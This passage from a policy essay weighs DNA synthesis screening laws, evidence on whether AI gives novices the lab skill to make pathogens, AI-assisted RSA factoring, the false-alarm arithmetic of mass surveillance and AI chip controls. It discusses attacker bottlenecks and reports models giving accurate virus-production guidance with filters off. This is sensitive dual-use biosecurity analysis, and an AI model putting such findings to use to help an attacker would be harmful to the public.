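A law could close the first gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to anyone in the United States, whoever pays for the research. It explicitly covers benchtop synthesizers and resellers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on sequence and customer screening, backed by audits and surprise tests. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

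The bill leaves the department to decide how manufacturers should screen what their machines make after they are sold. It is also unclear whether a university that sells one used machine would count as a reseller. Congress has not passed the bill or a similar one in the House of Representatives, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

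Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also calls for mandatory screening. Its signatories include life scientists, technologists, former White House officials and, according to IFP, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It covers benchtop synthesizers, and its advice on them largely matches that of the US health department. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that the UK guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition. According to IFP, the UK government named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, and researchers have estimated that each pound spent on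 it would save society £3.50 in expected pandemic losses.

The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the rule to be adopted in 2027, so as of late 2026 it imposes no duties. They say it would apply to all businesses that sell or manufacture nucleic acids in the EU. That might cover a biotech company that makes DNA on its own machine, since it could count as a manufacturer, but it is less clear that it would cover a company that sells only the machines.

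In the meantime, American rules may influence suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want this business have a reason to comply. IFP reports that at least one German supplier has adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

This pressure may work less well on machine makers. A DNA supplier that has set up screening for American orders can cheaply extend it to all orders, but a manufacturer could sell a locked machine in the United States and an unlocked one elsewhere. Nothing in the unlocked machine would stop a later owner from taking it across a border. The United States and other members of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls, can require a licence for some shipments.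 These controls apply to machines designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 bases, over 12 times the length SYNTAX could make in 2024.

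## Having the tools and being able to use them

Cheaper training, published weights and benchtop synthesizers give more people access to tools. The third premise of the case against narrow monitoring is that this increases the number of people capable of causing harm. But people who own a tool may not be able to use it, and most who can use it do not want to cause harm. It therefore helps to count separately the people who are equipped for a harmful act, those who could succeed at it and those who would try.

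### The scarcest input

Most harmful acts require several things at once, such as materials, a workplace and skill. Suppose an act has three requirements, which 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of a million people meet. If the requirements are independent, so that meeting one makes a person no more likely to meet another, the number of people who meet all three is

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1

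If falling prices let everyone get the tool, another 900,000 people would have it, but the number of capable people would rise only from one to ten.

In practice, the groups of people who meet each requirement usually overlap. A working virologist, for example, tends to have a laboratory and suppliers as well as skill. In the extreme case, everyone who meets a rarer requirement also meets the more common ones, so the number of capable people equals the number who meet the rarest requirement.

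| Requirement that everyone can now meet | Capable people if requirements are independent | Capable people if requirements fully overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| The one that 10% met | 10 | 1,000 |
| The one that 1% met | 100 | 1,000 |
| The one that 0.1% met | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If skill is the scarcest input and everyone who has it can already get DNA, cheaper DNA adds nobody to the group with both. The exponent *a* in the growth formula for the monitoring window would then be zero. Anything that supplied the skill would have a much larger effect.

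Counting the individuals who have both the tools and the ability to use them can understate the danger from organisations, since one member may have the laboratory and another the training. For this reason, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect organised groups to make more practical use of AI advice than lone attackers.

### Skill that instructions leave out

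Many historians of biological weapons think the scarcest input is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former US and Soviet weapons scientists. In the *Hear This Idea* podcast episode "Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons", she argues that they struggled most to acquire this knowledge, since much of the equipment also has civilian uses and is fairly easy to buy.

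The Soviet Union staffed a new facility called Vector in the 1970s with leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists at another weapons facility. The American programme recruited from the best universities but had no such teachers, and its veterans said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. Experience with one organism also helped little with another, so a team that switched organisms after a failure had to start learning again.

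Ordinary science has the same problem. A researcher from Belgium spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one step of an experiment, mastered it, but could not repeat it at home. His colleagues suspected that the water was the cause. In laser research, Western scientists disbelieved some Soviet measurements of sapphire until a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed them that the trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin. Even after watching him, they needed about a year to match his results.

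A case study of a former Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan, published by NCEEER, also concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a mass-casualty weapon.

This evidence comes largely from people recalling work they did decades earlier. The state programmes were also meant to produce weapons that an army could store and use reliably, a higher standard than a terrorist might set. Scientists spent part of those two decades discovering things that a later scientist could look up. The history is good evidence that expertise in biology does not transfer easily, but it can't show how long the same learning would take today.

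### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group with the will and the equipment but not the ability. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive by any non-state group yet discovered. The man in charge of the programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

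The cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of a liquid it believed was toxic and sprayed large volumes of it near Japan's parliament, an airport and two US naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

The same cult succeeded with chemistry, making the nerve agent sarin and killing 20 people in attacks in 1994 and 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports the explanation of Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members, that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's lead biologist had specialised in viruses but was trying to work with bacteria.

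Bleek warns against taking too much comfort from this. He thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the work, and a later group might be more competent. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, and the group probably never obtained a harmful strain. But he thinks several further obstacles would probably have stopped the group even if it had.

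People who attempt something before they have the skill can also give themselves away, and a long gap between trying and succeeding gives the authorities extra time to notice. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

### What AI might supply

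*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. One is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette. Another is the small adjustments that an expert could explain but nobody has written down. A third is communal knowledge, which is spread among specialists in different fields. An AI assistant may do little to improve a user's physical skill, but it can explain adjustments and combine knowledge from several fields. The paper suggests that Aum's lead biologist might have succeeded with such help. It adds that AI could make laboratory work look easier than it is, and if that persuades more people to try, one of them is more likely to succeed.

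In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely far too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian terrorist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them was Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights are public.

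The Norwegian case is weak evidence about biology if Danzig is right about chemistry and recipes. The conversations are better evidence, but they show only that the advice was accurate, not whether a beginner could follow it at a laboratory bench.

Written tests have the same limitation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialisms. A virologist who scores 22 per cent can still grow a virus, but a novice with access to the model might not be able to.

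### Novices at the bench

The largest test of that question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

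The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models' filters against dangerous requests were off.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
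| Forecasters' average prediction for the core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the raw result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because the tasks were much harder than the team expected.

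The AI group did better on other measures, including 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Its members also learned to grow cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by a factor of 1.32, with a 95 per cent range of 0.69 to 2.35.

By those figures, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices with the same laboratory would succeed without AI, and about 87 (anywhere from 45 to 155) would succeed with it. That gain is modest compared with a capable population that quadruples every year. Even without AI, about one novice in 15 succeeded with only the internet, a bench and roughly 150 hours of practice. More than half learned to grow cells without AI, although specialists had expected this to depend on personal teaching.

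The results could overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. Real novices would have to find their own laboratory and materials, do the full work and combine the steps, perhaps in secret. The results could also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters more than reading about it.

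The predictions came from a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues). According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial's outcome surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In METR's account, a member of the trial team calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

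### Problems that need only a computer

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. AI raised their accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (range 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The results appeared in February 2026, so the models tested were no newer than the start of that year.

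Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, though they warn against directly comparing figures from such different studies. Earlier models gave little help even with planning. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, which was not statistically significant.

Developers' own recent tests have found larger effects among trained people. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but assessors judged no plan fully workable. An earlier test with Claude Opus 4.5 found that AI roughly doubled experts' scores on a written virology task. Neither test involved laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that AI matches or beats experts on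 many tests of relevant knowledge, but that material barriers leave its effect on actual risk very uncertain.

It makes sense that trained people gain more from AI. Chan and colleagues note that someone who studied biology at university can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer, and that an expert can use AI to move into a neighbouring field. They describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

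Robots might eventually supply the physical skill too. Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly in three experiments, and that another system grew cells about as well as people do. These robots worked in prepared settings. *LabVLA* (2026), which trained a robot to follow laboratory instructions, did most of its testing in simulation and tried only four tasks on a real machine. It calls the remaining gap to trustworthy laboratory work substantial. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said that AI could help with parts of an experiment but could not connect the work at different stations in their laboratories. For now, a would-be attacker who relied on automation would need less skill but would have trouble finding suitable machines.

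### Breaking a factoring record

Mathematics offers a comparison that doesn't require a laboratory. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a key. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that researchers gauge its security with a published set of challenge numbers. The record for the largest one factored had stood at 829 bits since February 2020.

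On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that both used AI agents to adapt existing free software to run on graphics chips, and ran the computation on idle machines. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the advance as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough.

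The method was public and the software was free, but breaking keys still required modern chips and the engineering skill to make the software run fast on them. AI agents supplied much of that skill, so chips became the scarcer input. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents working with cryptographers reduced the cost further in November.

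Lu and Weis were engineers at AI companies, so their success doesn't show that an amateur with a laptop could do the same. It also doesn't threaten well-maintained systems. The usual modern key has 2,048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as the September record. Still, after more than six years without a new record, two individuals each set one within 16 days of each other.

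### Why biology lags behind hacking

An agent that factors a number into two primes can check its answer at once by multiplying them. An agent attacking a computer can usually see whether it got in, and can easily try again if it didn't. Anyone can then copy a program that works. In biology, a failed experiment can waste weeks or months, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, and scientists may never learn why it failed. When someone finally succeeds, others can't copy that person's skill the way they can copy a program.

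The number of people who can carry out a hack is therefore getting closer to the number who have the tools. A model such as Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out a whole network attack on its own, so its user needs much less skill than an attacker did a few years ago, although a well-defended target may still stop the attack. The third premise holds fairly well for hacking.

The argument is much weaker for novices in biology. Cheaper DNA and better advice have reached many people who still could not do the work, and the only large laboratory trial found that AI helped modestly at most. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that count everyone with a chatbot and a DNA supplier as a potential mass killer.

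Narrow monitoring could still fail even if no novice becomes capable of an attack. Most of the 180,000 genetics researchers Sotos counted presumably lack the specific skills for a biological attack, but they have laboratories, suppliers and years of practice. If AI supplied the missing skills, the number of capable people could grow from a few thousand specialists to well over the 50,000 that the authorities could monitor in the earlier example. The Cambridge trial did not test anyone like these researchers. METR warns that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run than studies of novices, and urges researchers to start piloting them now.

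## What happens to monitoring as the watched group grows

A larger group of capable researchers would matter because, according to the fifth premise, monitoring that is reliable and tolerable for a small group becomes unreliable and intolerable for a large one. As the group grows, monitoring costs more and produces more false alarms. It also becomes harder to list the group's members, and more of them are people who never agreed to be watched. Rising cost is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, and no longer being able to list the members may be the most damaging.

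### Names on a register

US authorities can check the 8,902 people approved to work with dangerous pathogens because they all applied for approval. Their employers know where they work and what they handle, and anyone who finds the checks intolerable can work on something else. If the authorities make a mistake, an innocent scientist loses access to certain samples, which may damage their career but doesn't put them in prison.

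People who download an open-weight model or buy a used DNA synthesizer aren't on any register. A state that can't identify them has to search the whole population. If a million Americans could carry out some attack and nobody knew which million, the authorities would have to examine about 340 million people, or 340 for each capable person.

When the authorities can no longer list who is capable, the number of people under surveillance can jump to the whole population, even if few people are capable yet, rather than always rising steadily with the number of capable people. Ten thousand unknown people may be harder to monitor than 100,000 licensed ones, so targeted monitoring can fail while the authorities still have plenty of capacity to watch more people.

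### Ten false alarms or a hundred thousand

Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | 10,000 professionals | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of plotters | 0.01 | 100 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10 | About 100,000 |
| Plotters caught, on average | 0.0099 | 99 |
| Plotters missed, on average | 0.0001 | 1 |
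| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

The last row is the same for both groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) notes that an alarm's reliability doesn't depend on population size if the share of plotters stays constant. Alarms become less reliable when the population grows but the number of plotters doesn't. This happens when the authorities lose the list. In the American example, they would wrongly flag about 340,000 people while looking for the one expected plotter who has the capability.

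Even when alarms are equally reliable, each one has to be investigated. If that takes 50 hours, checking the ten professionals would take one investigator about three months, while checking the 100,000 members of the public would take roughly 2,800 investigators a full year. A large state could employ that many, but it would investigate about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter it found.

The plotters it missed would be a worse problem. The chance that the professionals include a plotter whom the detector misses is about one in 10,000. Among 100 million people with 100 plotters, the chance that it misses at least one is 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the detector would have to catch 99.99 per cent of plotters. A detector can therefore be good enough for a small group but inadequate for a large one with the same error rates.

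Real detectors would probably do much worse than this one. Plots to commit mass murder are so rare that even measuring a detector's accuracy would be hard.

Bostrom wrote that if easily made nuclear bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The detector in the example flags about 1,010 innocent people per plotter, ten times as many, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000 to match his ratio. His figure is a guess about what frightened people would support, and he doesn't say that they would be right. He also thinks that without such obvious disasters the political will might never appear.

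Bostrom mentions a milder policy than prison for people flagged on weak suspicion, which is to keep them away from the necessary equipment and materials. This would do much less harm to the 100,000 innocent people, but it works only if the state can control those materials.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an imagined system of universal surveillance, shows what might replace a list of people to watch. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send a drone or a police unit.

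People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover the area, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the tags would cost. For eight billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

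AI may make the analysis cheaper still. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates the cost of having an AI model examine one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million security cameras in the United States. At 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the total would be about $30 billion a year, or roughly $90 per resident. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million after two years.

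Falling prices are the best reply to the fifth premise. If the price of monitoring fell tenfold every year, monitoring would easily keep pace with the capable population, which quadruples every year in the earlier growth model. But Patel's calculation covers only the computing, and installing cameras in private rooms and paying officers to respond would not become ten times cheaper every year. Most existing cameras watch public places, not home laboratories, and one frame every ten seconds would miss a great deal.

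Time may be a tighter limit than money. Bostrom expects a system like his to take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. A dangerous discovery could leave far less time than that, so the system might have to exist before anyone knew of the danger. He suggests that a government could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused. He accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

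*I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a legal brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google argue that the devices and data streams needed to monitor a whole population with AI already exist. This could make it much faster to set up monitoring of American streets and shops. It would help less against a weapon that could start a pandemic from anywhere, which Bostrom thinks would require adequate controls in every country.

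### Whether AI would make fewer mistakes

When analysis is cheap enough to run continuously, it can produce more false alarms because it checks each person many times. If the detector in the example made a new decision about everyone each day with the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 people a day, and the average innocent person about once every three years.

Collecting more data about each person can also cause a system to flag more innocent people. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and purchases made. Each fact has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a suspicious pattern by coincidence, so an innocent person has five matches on average. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226. If the system tracked 2,000 facts and kept the same threshold,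 his formula would give about 83,000.

Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale, neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. This is too pessimistic if it means that large-scale monitoring can never be useful. One of his tests is very strict, because it counts a system as unreliable when it is nearly certain to flag even one innocent person. In his own model, a high enough threshold makes alarms trustworthy, although the system then misses more plotters.

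His model also counts coincidences without weighing how revealing each one is. An investigator would learn far more from an unexplained order for smallpox DNA than from 15 odd purchases. Pollanen himself contrasts mass surveillance with forensic DNA matching, where the chance of a false match can be one in a trillion. At that rate, police can search a database of a million people and expect almost no coincidental matches.

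AI could therefore reduce false alarms by finding better evidence. Suppose a second check, as accurate as the first, examines everyone the detector flags. If the two checks make mistakes independently, only about 100 innocent people remain under suspicion, along with 98 of the 100 plotters. But two programs that read the same messages and purchase records will probably make many of the same mistakes. A biology student and a plotter may read the same papers and ask the same questions, and even a better program can't tell them apart if their data are the same.

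An independent check needs new information, perhaps from an interview or a laboratory visit, so greater accuracy tends to require greater intrusion. An officer in Bostrom's system could clear up many false alarms within minutes, but only because the officer could see and hear what the wearer was doing.

### Watching purchases and accounts

Monitoring things instead of people, as Christiano proposed, can avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose all 100 plotters in a population of 100 million need a special item that only 10,000 people buy. If the authorities apply the detector only to the buyers, it still catches 99 plotters but wrongly flags only about ten people, so more than nine in ten alarms are correct. Checks on people who order synthetic DNA can work this way. If half the population buys the item, as might be true of batteries, checking only the buyers still leaves half the false alarms.

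Accounts with AI companies are easy to list, but an enormous number of people have them. A case in Canada shows how hard it can be to act on what an account reveals. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI explained that its automated system detected a rule-breaking ChatGPT account in June 2025. Employees reviewed the account and banned it, but they didn't tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old user had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

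The software had flagged the right person, but the reviewers had to decide how much suspicion justified calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people review such cases because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance, though in this case the reviewers didn't recognise the danger either.

Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI later promised to notify the police even when a user names no target or time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, a company vice-president said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. A lower threshold may stop some future attacks, but it will also send police to more people who were angry, unwell or writing fiction. With the same error rate, a service with 100 million users would wrongly flag about as many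 people as a state monitoring 100 million citizens.

Banning people has limits too. Engadget notes that the attacker in the Canadian case had a second account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no account for a company to review.

Monitoring transactions becomes general surveillance when the authorities collect records of things nearly everyone does, combine them and use them to guess people's intentions. A DNA supplier that checks an order against a list of dangerous sequences learns little else about the customer. By contrast, *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites reporting that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and internet searches. These records might each seem harmless alone, but together they could reveal a person's religion, illnesses and friends.

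### Who controls the watchers

WBUR (2026) reported that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by attacking the company as "woke AI". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the military. An OpenAI researcher wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through analysis of commercially available information.

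That last condition matters because agencies can buy much of the data. Patel argues that Americans have no constitutional protection for information they give to banks, phone companies and email providers. This is somewhat too broad, because the Supreme Court has required a warrant for some phone-location records since 2018. But he is right that the lack of staff to read all the data has also protected people, and that AI removes this protection.

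The spread of AI also makes it harder for companies to stop a government from using it for surveillance. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough to monitor camera feeds within about a year of when the best closed models are. A government could then use an open model even if the companies objected.

Legal limits can fail as well. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) had authority to collect records "relevant" to an investigation and used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme for years. Windows on Theory adds that the public might never have heard of the overreach if Edward Snowden had not leaked documents about it in 2013. A system built to find people planning a pandemic could expand in the same way, because a government could decide that protesters or journalists were also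 relevant.

False alarms would fall unevenly on innocent people. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people. In one, heavier surveillance makes residents four times as likely to match any given suspicious pattern by chance. If people are flagged for matching at least three of 100 patterns, the more heavily watched neighbourhood has about 32,300 false alarms and the other has 1,400.

Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and should show officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could suppress catastrophic risks while protecting freedom at least as well as current arrangements do.

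Nielsen sees the secret police of East Germany and the Soviet Union as warnings. But he is surprised by how little harm large technology companies and the NSA seem to have done with the information they hold. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. Neither he nor Bostrom has a worked-out design, and it is unclear whether any safeguard would survive a government determined to remove it.

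Hanson also objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers. He doubts that anyone can sensibly weigh unlikely disasters that call for more control against unlikely disasters that call for less. Brewer (2022) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of worldwide surveillance in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* and concludes that it is not a good idea as things stand.

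### Reducing the number of willing people

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković would rather reduce the apocalyptic residual. He points out that experience can bring people into it or out of it, and proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends limiting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise people who are drawn to mass destruction.

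If he is right, intrusive surveillance could radicalise people into becoming attackers, and the increased danger would then seem to justify still more surveillance. Whether this would defeat the purpose depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stops half of all plots achieves nothing if it doubles the number of plotters, but one that stops 99 per cent still reduces the number of successful plots unless it makes plotters a hundred times as common. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest when surveillance is oppressive but only moderately effective.

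Ćirković supports the proposal with a novel and with scholarship on totalitarianism, but he doesn't measure how many would-be mass killers were radicalised this way. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, so totalitarian rule is not the only cause. He accepts that deradicalisation would not reduce the residual to zero and might only buy time.

That time is most valuable while few people are capable. If the expected number of people both willing and capable is 0.05, halving the willing share cuts the chance that at least one such person exists from about 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If the expected number is ten, halving the share lowers it to five, and the chance is still over 99 per cent.

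## Controls on AI chips

Nobody can make an advanced chip without a factory, so some AI policy researchers expect controls on chips to keep working even after knowledge of how to build dangerous AI has spread.

### What makes a chokepoint last

A scarce input remains a chokepoint only while few suppliers can make it, since otherwise a buyer refused by one could go to another. It must have no good substitute, and the authorities must be able to detect people who make or hold it without permission. Each user must also continue to need a large quantity, because small amounts are easier to buy, steal and hide.

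That last condition can fail even when controls on production work well. Suppose factories make 1,000 kilograms of a material each year and thieves steal one kilogram of it. If a weapon requires ten kilograms, the thieves need ten years to collect enough for one. With a better design that requires only ten grams, they can make 100 weapons from one year's theft.

### Uranium and the centrifuge

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running test of controlling a technology by restricting a material it needs. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb designers usually want uranium with about 90 per cent. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium partly by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, in a building half a mile long at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Few countries could afford such a plant, and it would have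 been very hard to hide.

The gas centrifuge made enrichment much easier to conceal. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and a pipe carries the lighter gas to the next machine. Centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth as much electricity as the older method. A plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and use less power than a supermarket.

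The design also spread from person to person. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who helped develop the centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt it in Virginia after his release. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran kept its plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

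Pakistan is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states that made its first bombs with uranium enriched in centrifuges. Libya bought crates of centrifuge parts but never got a plant working, which fits the evidence from biology that equipment is of little use without practical skill. Centrifuges made enriched uranium cheaper to produce, but a bomb still required kilograms of it.

Scarce material only partly explains why more states don't have the bomb. Many that could have built one chose not to, and treaties, inspections and the protection of nuclear-armed allies made that choice easier. The nuclear record shows that a chokepoint can survive after the scarce input becomes much cheaper to make, but not how many states would have the bomb if the amount of uranium needed had fallen too.

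### The proposal to treat chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. They want to keep terrorists and small hostile states from using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Chip controls are one of three layers in their plan, along with protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public.

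The case for controlling chips begins with AI's dependence on compute. The leading companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data, and models trained with more compute score higher on standard tests, with a correlation of over 95 per cent. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count and locate them, which they can't do with an algorithm.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, and their plan doesn't depend on perfect enforcement. They expect most of the reduction to come from export controls. They also think rival powers could cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it, and China and the United States might cooperate on AI chips for the same reason.

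Governments can intervene at several points in the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. Other firms then build the chips into servers and sell them to data centres, which may rent them to thousands of customers. A government can therefore supervise chip production much more easily than chip use.

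Controls on the chip supply are incomplete, because China's Huawei sells AI chips made without ASML's most advanced machines. But a newcomer would need years of work and billions of dollars to match the best factories. Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling equipment use 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared sites easily.

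### Licences and records

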